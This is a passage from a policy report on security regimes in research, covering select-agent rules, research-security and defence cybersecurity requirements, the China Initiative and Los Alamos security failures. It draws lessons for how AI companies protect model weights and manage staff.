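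Scientists welcomed NSDD-189, and the American Institute of Physics's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called it a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* expressed more suspicion, pointing to a loophole that still allowed restrictions under other laws. That suspicion proved fair, as COGR, an association of research universities, noted in 2001 that the directive was still in force but that Congress had meanwhile moved all satellites, including research satellites, to a different set of export controls.

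The four conditions are still a useful test for an AI company deciding which work to compartmentalize. An unpublished training method could meet all four if a rival could use it within weeks and nobody else had discovered it, but a method that three competitors had already published would fail the fourth. The panel's reassuring finding about universities does not apply to AI companies, because they now hold the most advanced technology themselves.

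### Select agents, step by step

The select agent rules apply only to a list of pathogens and toxins. Congress tightened the rules after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001. The CDC and the US Department of Agriculture have jointly run the current Federal Select Agent Program since 2003. Universities and colleges make up 36% of the organizations it regulates.

To register, an organization tells the programme which agents it wants to keep, who will handle them, what work they will do and in which rooms. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which the organization must normally renew at least every three years. The organization also needs approval for many later changes. In 2024 the programme approved 960 amendments, of which 551 modified the description of a research project. In principle, the approval requirement addresses a problem that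 contributed to several laboratory accidents, in which researchers changed a procedure without asking anyone. But scientists at the CDC still made such changes in 2014, when its own laboratories were subject to these rules.

The FBI then conducts a security risk assessment of each person who wants access, searching electronic records for anything that legally bars them, such as a serious criminal conviction or unlawful presence in the country. Approval lasts three years, and 8,902 people had it at the end of 2024. That year, the FBI identified 18 people who were legally barred. Four appealed, and none succeeded.

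A records check cannot identify a dangerous employee whose record is clean. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist with authorized access to anthrax, sent the 2001 anthrax letters, although he died before any trial and some scientists doubt the evidence. Organizations that hold the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, must therefore also assess whether staff are suitable and continue to review them. In 2024 this requirement applied to 119 of the 230 registered organizations.

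Inspectors from the Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024, and they can arrive unannounced. The programme suspended or revoked no registrations that year, but it referred one organization for a possible fine over its inventory and records. It issued all 197 of its final inspection reports for 2024 within its target of 30 business days. For 2025 it issued 164 reports, 88% of them on time. A lapse in government funding during 2025 probably explains some of the delay.

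Finally, laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release. A release includes a needle prick or a spill outside a protective cabinet, as well as an escape from the building. In 2024 the programme received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. Nobody fell ill from the releases. The missing material was recovered in one of the losses, and the other eight were record-keeping problems, such as a used-up vial still listed in the inventory.

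Unregistered laboratories, typically hospital and diagnostic laboratories that discover what a patient's sample contained after handling it, submitted 190 of the 273 release reports. They also accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical follow-up, so most of the people exposed worked outside the registration system. This doesn't prove that registration prevents exposures, because registered laboratories know when they have an agent such as anthrax and can prepare for it.

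The lack of reported thefts is only mildly reassuring. A thief can take a trace of bacteria from a vial and grow as much as they want, and the freezer inventory will still be correct. Copying model weights also leaves the originals in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

The best natural experiment on how the select agent rules affected research costs compares work before and after 2002. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) counted papers on anthrax and Ebola virus, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the rules, as a control. They found that the number of papers and authors grew after 2002, although they had looked for signs that scientists were abandoning the field. However, the federal money spent per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold. The rules probably explain only part of this increase, because Congress also greatly increased biodefence funding after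 the 2001 anthrax letters, and some of that money paid for buildings and for projects that would not previously have won a grant.

According to legal notes reproduced by CustomsMobile, government officials were also concerned that complex and poorly coordinated oversight could discourage legitimate research. As part of their response, they created Tier 1 so that the strictest measures would apply to fewer agents. This is close to the Corson panel's approach.

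### Research security above $50 million

NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum of January 2021, covers whole institutions instead of particular organisms. It concerns research security, the protection of research from theft and improper foreign influence. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued detailed guidelines on 9 July 2024. They apply to universities, nonprofit research institutions and federally funded research centres that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money. The threshold is a three-year average in 2022 dollars, according to *New Federal Guidelines for Research Security Programs at Covered Institutions* (2024).

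A covered institution must certify that it has a programme with four parts. AIP and JD Supra's *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline* describe them:

- **Cybersecurity.** Universities must follow a resource for research institutions from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency.
- **Foreign travel.** Staff receive briefings and protection for their devices and data. The institution reports where they go if a funding agency thinks the risk warrants it.
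- **Security training.** Staff learn about threats, including insider threats.
- **Export controls.** People who work with controlled technology learn what they may not share with foreigners.

In late 2026 these programmes were still taking shape. Under the original timetable set out by SRAI (2024), a society of research administrators, agencies had until January 2025 to submit plans, and their new policies were due to take effect in July 2025. Institutions then had up to 18 months to comply, until around January 2027. However, according to Ropes & Gray's *Final Issuance of Federal Guidelines for Security in Scientific Research* (2024), individual funding agencies oversee the requirements, so a university's actual deadline depends on who funds it.

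The National Science Foundation has required senior researchers to complete security training since October 2025. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, has required standard forms for disclosing other support since 25 January 2026.

The $50 million threshold is easy to administer, but it is based on a university's funding, not on how dangerous its research could be. A university with $51 million in grants for sociology and crop science has to run the full programme, while one with $49 million and an advanced chip laboratory does not. Akin Gump's *Research Security Program Guidelines Have (Finally) Arrived* notes that OSTP encouraged agencies to extend the duties to other kinds of organization above the threshold, but the university with $49 million would still be exempt.

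Researchers could evaluate the programmes by comparing institutions just above the $50 million threshold with those just below it, which should otherwise be similar. There may be too few institutions near the threshold to detect a small effect, and researchers would need to measure something more common than theft, such as compromised accounts.

### Certification for defence contractors

The Defense Department has dealt with university cybersecurity for longer. Since the end of 2017, contractors that handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, have had to meet 110 security requirements written by NIST. For years, they largely attested to their own compliance. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) adds outside checks for some of them.

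| CMMC level | Information it protects | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | The same, where the most capable state hackers are a concern | 110 plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

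The department began writing CMMC into new contracts on 10 November 2025. In the first year it mostly accepted self-assessments. The second phase, in which many Level 2 contracts require an outside assessment, was due to start on 10 November 2026. The department plans to finish the rollout in November 2028.

An organization at Level 2 starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it fails, depending on how serious the failure is. Failing to protect against malicious software loses five. An organization with at least 88 points can get a temporary certificate if its gaps are mostly minor and it closes them within 180 days. The limit on gaps prevents an organization from making up for a serious weakness by meeting many minor requirements.

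University projects that will publish everything normally handle no controlled information, so Level 2 does not apply to them, but it does apply to projects that receive unpublished military data. The controlled information category has in practice enlarged the gray area that Corson's panel wanted to keep narrow, and universities and the government have gone to court over whether a project was covered.

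### Penn State and Georgia Tech

In both disputes the government relied on the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. A whistleblower who brings the case receives a share of the recovery. The government must prove that the contractor misrepresented something that mattered to payment, but it does not have to prove that a security breach occurred.

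Pennsylvania State University agreed in October 2024 to pay $1.25 million to settle federal allegations that it had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in 15 contracts or subcontracts with the Defense Department and NASA between 2018 and 2023. The university had allegedly given false dates for when it would fix known gaps, failed to carry out its plans to fix them, and used a cloud provider that did not meet Defense Department standards. The whistleblower, a former chief information officer of the university's Applied Research Laboratory, received $250,000. Penn State did not admit liability.

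The Georgia Tech case shows more about culture. Its Astrolavos Lab did cyber-defence research for the Air Force and the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA. According to the government's complaint of August 2024, the lab had no security plan until at least February 2020 and ran no antivirus software until December 2021. The professor in charge objected to installing it, and the university allegedly approved his refusal, against its own policy, to satisfy him. The complaint described researchers who brought in large government contracts as having the status of star quarterbacks.

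The government also alleged that Georgia Tech had reported a security score of 98 out of 110 for its whole campus in December 2020. The campus had no single system to score, and the government called the environment the score was meant to describe fictitious.

Georgia Tech replied that the government's case was "entirely off base". It said that the work involved no confidential information, that the government had told it the research needed no cybersecurity restrictions, and that nobody had stolen any data. In effect, it claimed the protection for open research that dates back to NSDD-189. On 30 September 2025 its research corporation agreed to pay $875,000 without admitting liability, so no court ruled on that argument. The two whistleblowers, who had worked on the university's cybersecurity team, shared about $201,000.

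According to the complaint, which presents only the government's side, years of requests from security staff had not persuaded the laboratory to install the software. Georgia Tech then stopped invoicing the government for the laboratory's work, fearing that the invoices would be false claims. Within days, the professor dropped his objection and the laboratory installed the software. Like the third letter that Basbug and colleagues described, this suggests that a threat to funding works where requests do not.

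The whistleblowers in both cases were security staff who knew about the weaknesses but could not get their employers to fix them, as James Reason and Diane Vaughan would expect. The settlements may encourage universities to listen to such staff, but they may equally lead university lawyers to discourage candid e-mails about security gaps.

### Biological research since May 2025

Federal rules on dangerous biological research changed abruptly in 2025. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) describes the instructions NIH gave universities in January for following a 2024 government policy on research that others could misuse and on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research (research that makes a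 pathogen more harmful or transmissible) and ordered agencies to replace the 2024 policy. In June, NIH began ending or suspending projects, according to the University of Maine's *Research Compliance* (2025).

The replacement arrived on 20 July 2026, as the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The earlier policies relied on lists of organisms. The new one can apply to any biological agent if the work could have significant negative consequences for society and has one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more transmissible or helping it evade immunity or treatment. The government will not fund research that meets this definition. Work that only might meet it needs a review:

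1. The PI decides whether the project could qualify and signs a statement.
2. If it could, a university committee of at least five qualified people helps the PI weigh risks and benefits and plan how to keep the work out of the prohibited category. The plan can include cybersecurity and limits on access.
3. A single independent federal body reviews the plan, ideally within 90 days, and advises the funding agency.
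4. If the agency funds the work, the university committee checks at least once a year that the PI is following the plan.

A principal investigator whose experiment unexpectedly appears to exceed the permitted limits must stop immediately and notify the university and the funder within 24 hours. This is a sensible way to handle researchers who drift from an approved procedure. The select agent rules are unchanged, and purely computational research remains exempt unless a foreign entity of concern is involved.

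An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years. Every award must also state that compliance is material to payment, which makes it easier to sue violators under the False Claims Act. Each year, federal reviewers may audit a random sample of up to a quarter of the statements in which principal investigators declare that a project raises no concern.

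One of these penalties conflicts with a just culture. A PI who fails to recognize that an experiment has become dangerous can lose funding, much like one who lies about it. Agencies have discretion over penalties and could reserve the harshest for deceit. If they don't, a scientist who notices a problem late may decide it is safer to say nothing.

Scientists also object that they cannot tell what the government has banned. The same policy asks them to weigh possible medical benefits against harm when applying its definition, and two careful people could easily reach different answers. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, says in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that implementation could range from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is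 meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a representative of the American Society for Microbiology says the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects paused until the agency issues its own instructions. The instructions were due by 17 November 2026, 120 days after the policy, but NIH does not appear to have published them by early December. Some scientists have therefore waited about a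 year and a half to learn whether they may continue.

NIH is separately revising its ordinary biosafety oversight. Its existing guidelines cover research with engineered genetic material, so a laboratory that grows an unmodified dangerous microbe can fall outside them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes one policy for all biohazards, with less paperwork for low-risk work. Institutions would have to report any incident in a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory, including a potential exposure (NIH, 2026). Public comments closed on 19 October 2026, and the proposal is still a draft.

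Most of these rules reach only institutions that take federal money. In the July policy, the government asks others to follow similar procedures voluntarily and warns that failing to do so could affect their future funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same gap in new rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA and argues that Congress should close it. Funding conditions would have even less influence on AI companies, which get most of their money from investors and customers.

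### What universities pay for compliance

COGR estimated in 2022 that the disclosure rules under NSPM-33 alone would cost smaller institutions an average of over $100,000 each in the first year, and larger ones over $400,000. COGR represents the universities that pay, so it has a reason to choose high figures. The Defense Department estimated that a Level 2 CMMC assessment would cost a larger organization about $118,000 over three years. That figure excludes the cost of the security measures, because the department assumed that contractors had already adopted them.

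These sums are small next to a research budget of $50 million, and they would be trivial for an AI company. The greater burden is probably on researchers' time. Neither estimate captures this burden well, and the Dias study suggests that it can be large.

Universities may also comply only on paper. If the government was right about Georgia Tech, a campus could report a score of 98 while one of its laboratories ran no antivirus software. A university can easily certify that everyone has completed required training, but the phishing study at UC San Diego Health suggests that such training may do little to change behaviour. An outside assessor who inspects machines is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, which is a good argument for the second phase of CMMC.

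### The China Initiative

The US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. It had some successes. In 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

Under the Justice Department's China Initiative, prosecutors increasingly charged academics with failing to disclose Chinese funding or affiliations. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases under the initiative by December 2021, and only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90% of the 148 defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. Several cases against academics failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021, and prosecutors dropped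 their charges against Gang Chen of MIT in 2022.

The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Its national security chief, Matthew Olsen, said he had found no prosecution driven by prejudice, but that the initiative had created a harmful perception of bias. NIH had meanwhile asked universities about the foreign ties of 246 scientists, most of them Asian. *Science* reported in 2023 that 103 of them had lost their jobs.

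*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of the respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 42% were afraid to conduct research. The sample was not random, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond. Publication records in the same study show that more scientists of Chinese descent left the United States after 2018, but departures were already rising, and the pandemic and better jobs in China also contributed.

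Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) compared American life scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China with those whose foreign collaborators were elsewhere. After the NIH investigations began, the first group became less productive relative to the second, especially when citations were taken into account. Since both groups worked internationally, a general decline in foreign collaboration is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but other tensions between the United States and China could explain some of it.

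No comparable study has measured how much theft the China Initiative prevented. Deterrence is hard to observe, so the benefit could be larger than the number of convictions suggests. OSTP's July 2024 guidelines at least acknowledge the damage. FABBS's *OSTP Releases Research Security Guidance* (2024) explains that the guidelines aim to protect research without worsening discrimination or xenophobia, though scientists still worry about international partnerships.

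Repeating this mistake would badly hurt AI companies. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Suppose a company has 380 such researchers and two of them are spies. Barring all 380 from sensitive work would exclude 189 honest researchers for each spy, and would not stop a thief from anywhere else. Foreign governments put pressure on their citizens abroad, often through relatives, so a company has reason to offer those employees confidential help. It can protect its weights with less sacrifice by limiting what anyone can copy, wherever they were born.

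## The nuclear weapons laboratories as a historical case

Few research organizations have combined academic habits with secrecy for as long as Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. The University of California ran it for the US government from the Second World War until 2006. Its staff worked behind fences and armed guards, under a law that made weapon designs secret. Official reviewers still found basic weaknesses in its security after more than sixty years.

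### Open meetings inside the fence

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, wanted to divide the work into sealed compartments. According to Nuclear Museum, a history site, workers learned only what their own jobs required and could discuss those jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

Groves had to make concessions to attract scientists. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's scientific director, wanted to hire the physicists Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, who doubted that research could go well under military command. According to *The Manhattan Project*, Groves and James Conant, President Roosevelt's science adviser, promised in a letter that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943. The Army never took it over, even after 1943.

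Oppenheimer also held a weekly colloquium to discuss the whole project. Groves objected, and Oppenheimer replied that the meetings were good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from other sites, although Los Alamos needed that information.

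Compartmentalizing information could make work dangerous as well as slow. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant were storing uranium solution without knowing that too much in one place could start a chain reaction. The Army let Feynman explain this to them only after Los Alamos refused to take responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could.

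Openness also made the laboratories more vulnerable to espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos from 1944 and passed its design to Soviet intelligence. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied that design. Historians commonly estimate that spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

Stricter compartments might not have stopped Fuchs, because he worked on the most sensitive part of the design. The compromise over the colloquium also admitted people by rank, which is a poor guide to who will steal secrets. It let Fuchs attend and excluded technicians, but one technician, the Army machinist David Greenglass, passed the Soviets sketches of parts from his workshop.

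Oppenheimer's laboratory produced a working bomb about 27 months after it opened, but Groves lost the secret within a few years. That was probably a good trade-off for a country at war, but it would be a worse one for an AI company whose lead over its rivals is only a few months.

### The Rudman report

In 1949 the departing security director of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the laboratories, complained that field offices controlled so much that he had little authority left. Fifty years later, a presidential panel made much the same complaint about the Energy Department, which had inherited the laboratories.

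In 1995 American intelligence obtained a classified Chinese document that described seven American nuclear warheads. In March 1999, with suspected Chinese espionage in the news, President Clinton asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to review security at the weapons laboratories. The board's report, *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* (1999), is usually called the Rudman report after the board's chairman, the former senator Warren Rudman. In 90 days, a four-member panel and its staff interviewed more than 100 witnesses, reviewed more than 700 documents and visited five laboratories and plants.

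They found that the laboratories were good at keeping intruders out. Los Alamos had more than four weapons for every armed security officer. Its handling of people and information was much worse, as it was at the other sites. One laboratory had given the clearance for nuclear weapons data to more than 2,000 employees who did not need it. The department's own audits recorded how long it took to fix known problems:

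| Problem | Months |
|---|---|
| Classified documents still assigned to an employee who had died | 11 |
| 2,750 of 3,000 unclassified terminals connected to a classified network | 31 |
| Writing a work order to replace a lock protecting nuclear information | 35 |
| Repairing a doorknob that stuck open and gave access to sensitive areas | 45 |

The panel blamed a deeply rooted culture of low regard for security. It described managers' attitudes as ranging from "half-hearted, grudging accommodation to smug disregard". It thought nuclear physicists resented rules written by administrators who didn't understand their work. One laboratory was told to monitor outgoing e-mail and did so, but ignored the attachments. A manager elsewhere reportedly implied that an unsecured safe was not really a lapse, because the lock had to be jiggled before the door would open.

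Much of the panel's evidence concerns organization. Sandia, another weapons laboratory, had answered to nine security offices in the Energy Department. When asked whom they reported to, senior officials said it depended. The department had had nine secretaries in 22 years, so its permanent staff could defeat a reform by waiting for the reformer to leave. President Clinton ordered changes to counterintelligence in February 1998, but the plan for carrying them out did not reach the laboratories until more than a year later.

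The panel therefore recommended mainly organizational changes. It wanted a new agency for nuclear weapons, either largely self-governing within the Energy Department or fully independent, with a short chain of command and a director who would serve at least five years. Its model for security was the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. A security official there took part in decisions at every level, with a vote equal to any programme manager's, and each satellite programme paid for most of its security from its own budget. Congress created a largely self-governing agency within the Energy Department, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which began work in 2000.

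The panel called the previous 20 years "a controlled experiment of a sort", because organizations such as the space agency NASA had advanced science with a respectable security record. The comparison is weak because NASA publishes much of its work, and a respectable record can also mean that nobody noticed the thefts. The panel was more careful about the damage at the weapons laboratories, which it thought might be unknowable. Its report is good evidence that the laboratories were careless, but provides little evidence of how much damage the carelessness did.

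### Wen Ho Lee and two lost hard drives

Investigators of the suspected Chinese espionage focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist in the Los Alamos division that designs warheads. The Rudman panel thought their search was too narrow. They considered only one of the seven warheads and only bomb designers at the national laboratories, although the Defense Department and private contractors had held the same information for years. They could also have easily checked Lee's work computer, because he had signed waivers in 1995 allowing officials to monitor it. The FBI learned of the waivers only shortly before the panel reported.

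The laboratory dismissed Lee in March 1999. Investigators then found that he had copied large amounts of weapon-design software to an unprotected network and to portable tapes, some of which they never recovered. In December prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling secret information, though not with passing it to anyone. He spent nine months in jail awaiting trial, mostly in solitary confinement.

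The case collapsed after an FBI agent admitted that he had given inaccurate testimony against Lee. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. The judge, James Parker, apologized to Lee in court for how the government had treated him.

Lee had broken an important rule, and a laboratory with a strong security culture would have caught and disciplined him early. Instead, the authorities overlooked the copying for years and then treated him as a spy. Many Asian American scientists believed investigators had singled Lee out for his ancestry, and two academic associations urged them not to take jobs at the weapons laboratories. The China Initiative later caused similar fear in universities.

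The damage to reporting was visible within months. *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000) reviews the loss of two hard drives at Los Alamos, which held weapons data for a team that disarms nuclear devices. Staff noticed on 7 May 2000 that the drives were missing. They were supposed to report this within eight hours, but senior managers did not hear of it until 1 June. A wildfire had closed the laboratory for about two weeks in May, which may explain part of the delay. The drives turned up behind a photocopier on 16 June.

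Baker and Hamilton, both former members of Congress, also held two meetings with staff. One participant said that a regional office of the Energy Department had encouraged people to report more violations a few years earlier, and that after reports rose sharply, officials "started coming after us". Another said they would have tried to work with the security office a year before, but were now scared and did not intend to talk to anybody. Some employees had taken second mortgages to pay lawyers.

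Baker and Hamilton recommended ending the "zero tolerance" policy so that people could report lapses without fear of undue reprisals, a proposal close to James Reason's idea of a just culture. The evidence comes from a small group whose colleagues were under investigation at the time, so nobody can separate the effects of the Lee case from those of the FBI's search for the drives. But the story about the regional office is specific, and it is consistent with the experience of CDC staff who feared reporting accidents after their director had promised action against those responsible.

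The review found the same confusion about responsibility that the Rudman panel had found. Some Energy Department officials thought the laboratory's managers were in charge of security, while the managers thought it was essentially the department's job. A former chairman of the university's own advisory committee on the laboratories did not know that the university was responsible. Anthropic and its testing supplier Irregular made a similar mistake in 2026, when apparently neither checked that a test environment was offline.

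### The 2004 stand-down

Los Alamos first tried a limited halt. The Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work* reported that the university had stopped some computer operations after the laboratory lost track of ten classified disks. The Government Accountability Office's *Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) describes how the laboratory then cut its stock of classified disks and removable drives from over 80,000 to about 35,000, after reports of missing disks in late 2003.

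On 7 July 2004 staff at Los Alamos reported two more classified disks missing. A week later a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. According to laboratory officials, employees had ignored procedures in both cases and then tried to cover up the incidents. On 16 July the director, Peter Nanos, stopped all work at the laboratory except critical tasks.

Managers also cited a worsening record. The laboratory had 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, compared with 81 in fiscal year 2002. If incidents occur independently, a difference that large would arise about one time in five even with no change in the underlying risk. The government's site manager had earlier discussed halting work at individual facilities instead, but he and the laboratory had not agreed on a plan.

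The laboratory and the government sorted its work into 384 activities and restarted the least risky first.

| Risk | Activities | Examples | When almost all resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | By mid-August 2004 |
| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work | End of August to November 2004 |
| High | 18 | Nuclear materials, classified disks | October 2004 to February 2005 |

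For low-risk work, supervisors met with each employee individually to confirm their commitment to the rules. Riskier work needed a self-assessment, a review by senior managers and approval from both Nanos and the site manager. The last activities at Los Alamos returned to normal in May 2005, more than ten months after the halt began. The CDC used a similar staged restart after its halt in 2014.

Staff identified 3,477 safety and security concerns during the halt, but only 430 had to be fixed before work resumed. The rest could wait, which suggests that a narrower halt might have been enough. But staff might not have looked as hard if they had still had their normal work to do.

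### Disks that never existed

The two missing disks had never existed. Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004) noted that reports of this were circulating by mid-August, a month into the halt. NNSA (2005) confirmed it on 28 January. The Spokesman-Review quoted an Energy Department memo's explanation that staff had entered bar codes for disks they expected to create but never did.

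A simple check would have exposed the error. SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reported that an inventory sheet listed the disks as present although nobody had done the inventory. The laboratory fired the two employees it held responsible. Baker and Hamilton had recommended bar codes in 2000 to keep track of such items, but bar codes only help if somebody checks that the items are there.

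A laboratory with a large stock should expect false alarms of this kind. If it has 35,000 disks and clerks make a mistake in one record in 10,000, each full inventory will show about 3.5 apparent losses. If the laboratory counts once a year and a thief takes a disk once in ten years, it will have about 35 false alarms for every theft. With 5,000 disks, it would have about five.

During the halt, Los Alamos destroyed about 15,000 items from its stock and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 central libraries, where security specialists counted them daily. This reduction was probably the most useful security result of the episode, and the laboratory might have achieved it without stopping its other work.

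### What the halt cost

The laboratory estimated the cost of the halt at $121 million, while NNSA put the upper limit at $370 million. Physics Today's *Missing Magazines Highlight Staff Distrust of Los Alamos Management* gave a range of $127 million to $500 million. Nobody can calculate the true cost, because the laboratory did not record how employees spent their time for most of the halt.

GAO illustrates the difference with a unit whose wages cost $10,000 a day and whose work is 40% low risk, 50% moderate and 10% high. Once only the high-risk work was still suspended, the laboratory would count $1,000 a day as the cost of the halt, while NNSA would count the full $10,000 until all work had resumed. The laboratory also left out most support costs; including them would have raised its estimate to about $155 million. The actual cost was probably between $155 million and $370 million, or about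 8% to 19% of a year's operating costs.

Almost all weapons programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005, and only one major delivery date changed. But Sandia could not build 300 weapon components because Los Alamos had stopped supplying a part, and some international nuclear inspectors went into the field without a training course that the laboratory had cancelled.

The government reimbursed nearly all the costs of the halt, although $14.3 million was still in dispute in late 2005. It cut the university's management fee for the year from a possible $8.7 million to $2.9 million. NNSA called this the largest fee reduction ever imposed on a national laboratory, but the $5.8 million cut was less than 5% of even the lowest estimate of the halt's cost.

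The laboratory suspended or fired more than a dozen employees, including managers. Physics Today's headline indicates that many of the rest distrusted those in charge. Nanos resigned in May 2005. The halt did not end dangerous behaviour. GAO counted at least three serious safety incidents after it began in which people had not followed procedures. In one, an employee inhaled acid fumes and went to hospital but did not tell management for seven weeks.

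The Los Alamos shutdown complicates the view that organizations improve when somebody can stop the work. Nanos stopped work there for months, with disappointing results. At Georgia Tech, a threat to one laboratory's funding worked within days. It was aimed at the professor who was refusing to comply, and he knew exactly what he had to do to end it. The Los Alamos shutdown affected thousands of people who had done nothing wrong, and most of them could do little to end it.

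### A new contractor

The Energy Department had decided in 2003, before the stand-down, to let other organizations compete to run Los Alamos. In June 2006 a consortium replaced the University of California, according to GAO. Its members included the engineering company Bechtel and the university itself.

Under the new contract, bidders could propose a maximum annual fee of between $53.4 million and $79.7 million, at least six times what the university could have earned in 2004. Performance determined 70% of the fee.

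Four months after the change, police investigating drugs at a trailer in Los Alamos found classified documents that a contract employee had taken home from the laboratory. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) described this as the latest in a series of high-profile incidents and called for long-term strategies to improve security. In October 2009, GAO reported that the laboratory's classified computer network still had significant weaknesses. Another consortium, again including the university, took over in 2018.

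Four months is too short to judge a new manager, and nobody knows how the university would have done if it had stayed in sole charge. Industrial companies had managed Sandia since 1949, yet the Rudman panel found chronic security problems there as well as at the other weapons laboratories. University management was therefore probably not the main cause, and an AI company should not expect to solve its own security problems just by hiring managers from industry.

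### How far the case applies to AI companies

The history of Los Alamos suggests that neglect and overreaction can feed each other. In this pattern, managers tolerate careless habits until a scandal breaks, then punish people severely, which makes staff less willing to report the next mistake. The events of 1999 and 2000 fit the pattern well. The 2004 episode fits less well, because staff reported the missing disks and the failure was a false inventory. The history of one laboratory can show that such a cycle is possible, but not how common it is.

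The case also shows that weak security can last for decades under constant criticism. The 1949 complaint about scattered authority would have been just as accurate in 1999. Part of the reason was political, since the laboratories answered to a department whose leaders changed every two or three years. An AI company's chief executive can stay much longer and can take an afternoon to change who has access to a model, so reform could be faster.

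The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone creates it, and people need a government clearance to see it. No comparable law covers model weights or training methods, and AI companies rely mainly on employment contracts and trade-secret law. Linwei Ding received less than a year in prison under trade-secret law. However, AI companies have more freedom than the laboratories to decide what is worth protecting, and can avoid restricting harmless work.

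AI models are harder to lock away than warhead designs because they serve commercial customers. A warhead design can stay useful for years in a vault, but a model earns money only while it is running on servers to answer customers' requests. A company could keep its unreleased models in something like the Los Alamos disk libraries, but not the ones it sells. Long halts are also harder for AI companies to afford. The government paid for the halt at Los Alamos, while AI companies that have halted some of their work had to bear the cost themselves while their competitors kept working.

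The largest difference between the weapons laboratories and AI companies may be where people can go when they leave. About 800 of the 7,500 university employees at Los Alamos left each year, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security and Other Issues Related to Out-Processing of Employees at Los Alamos* (2005). A warhead designer who wanted to stay in the same work had essentially one other American employer, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which had the same secrecy rules and, at the time, was run by the same university. An AI researcher can join a direct competitor and remember unpublished methods. Senior AI researchers therefore have the kind of bargaining power that Bacher and Rabi had in 1943. An AI company that treated them as the government treated the staff of Los Alamos in 2000 could drive them to competitors, along with its secrets.

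## What AI companies report having changed

Government auditors examined the 2004 halt in work at Los Alamos and published its cost. Anthropic and OpenAI also stopped some work in 2026 to improve security, but most of what outsiders know about the results comes from the companies.

### Anthropic puts hardening first

In early April 2026 Anthropic's security team directed the whole company to prioritise strengthening its defences over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic gave three reasons. Its model Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, staff were using so many autonomous AI agents that the usual access rules and monitoring no longer suited them, and the company was adding computer systems faster than a security team of fixed size could protect them. Anthropic did not mention its two leaks in March, which may well have made the order easier to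 give.

The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

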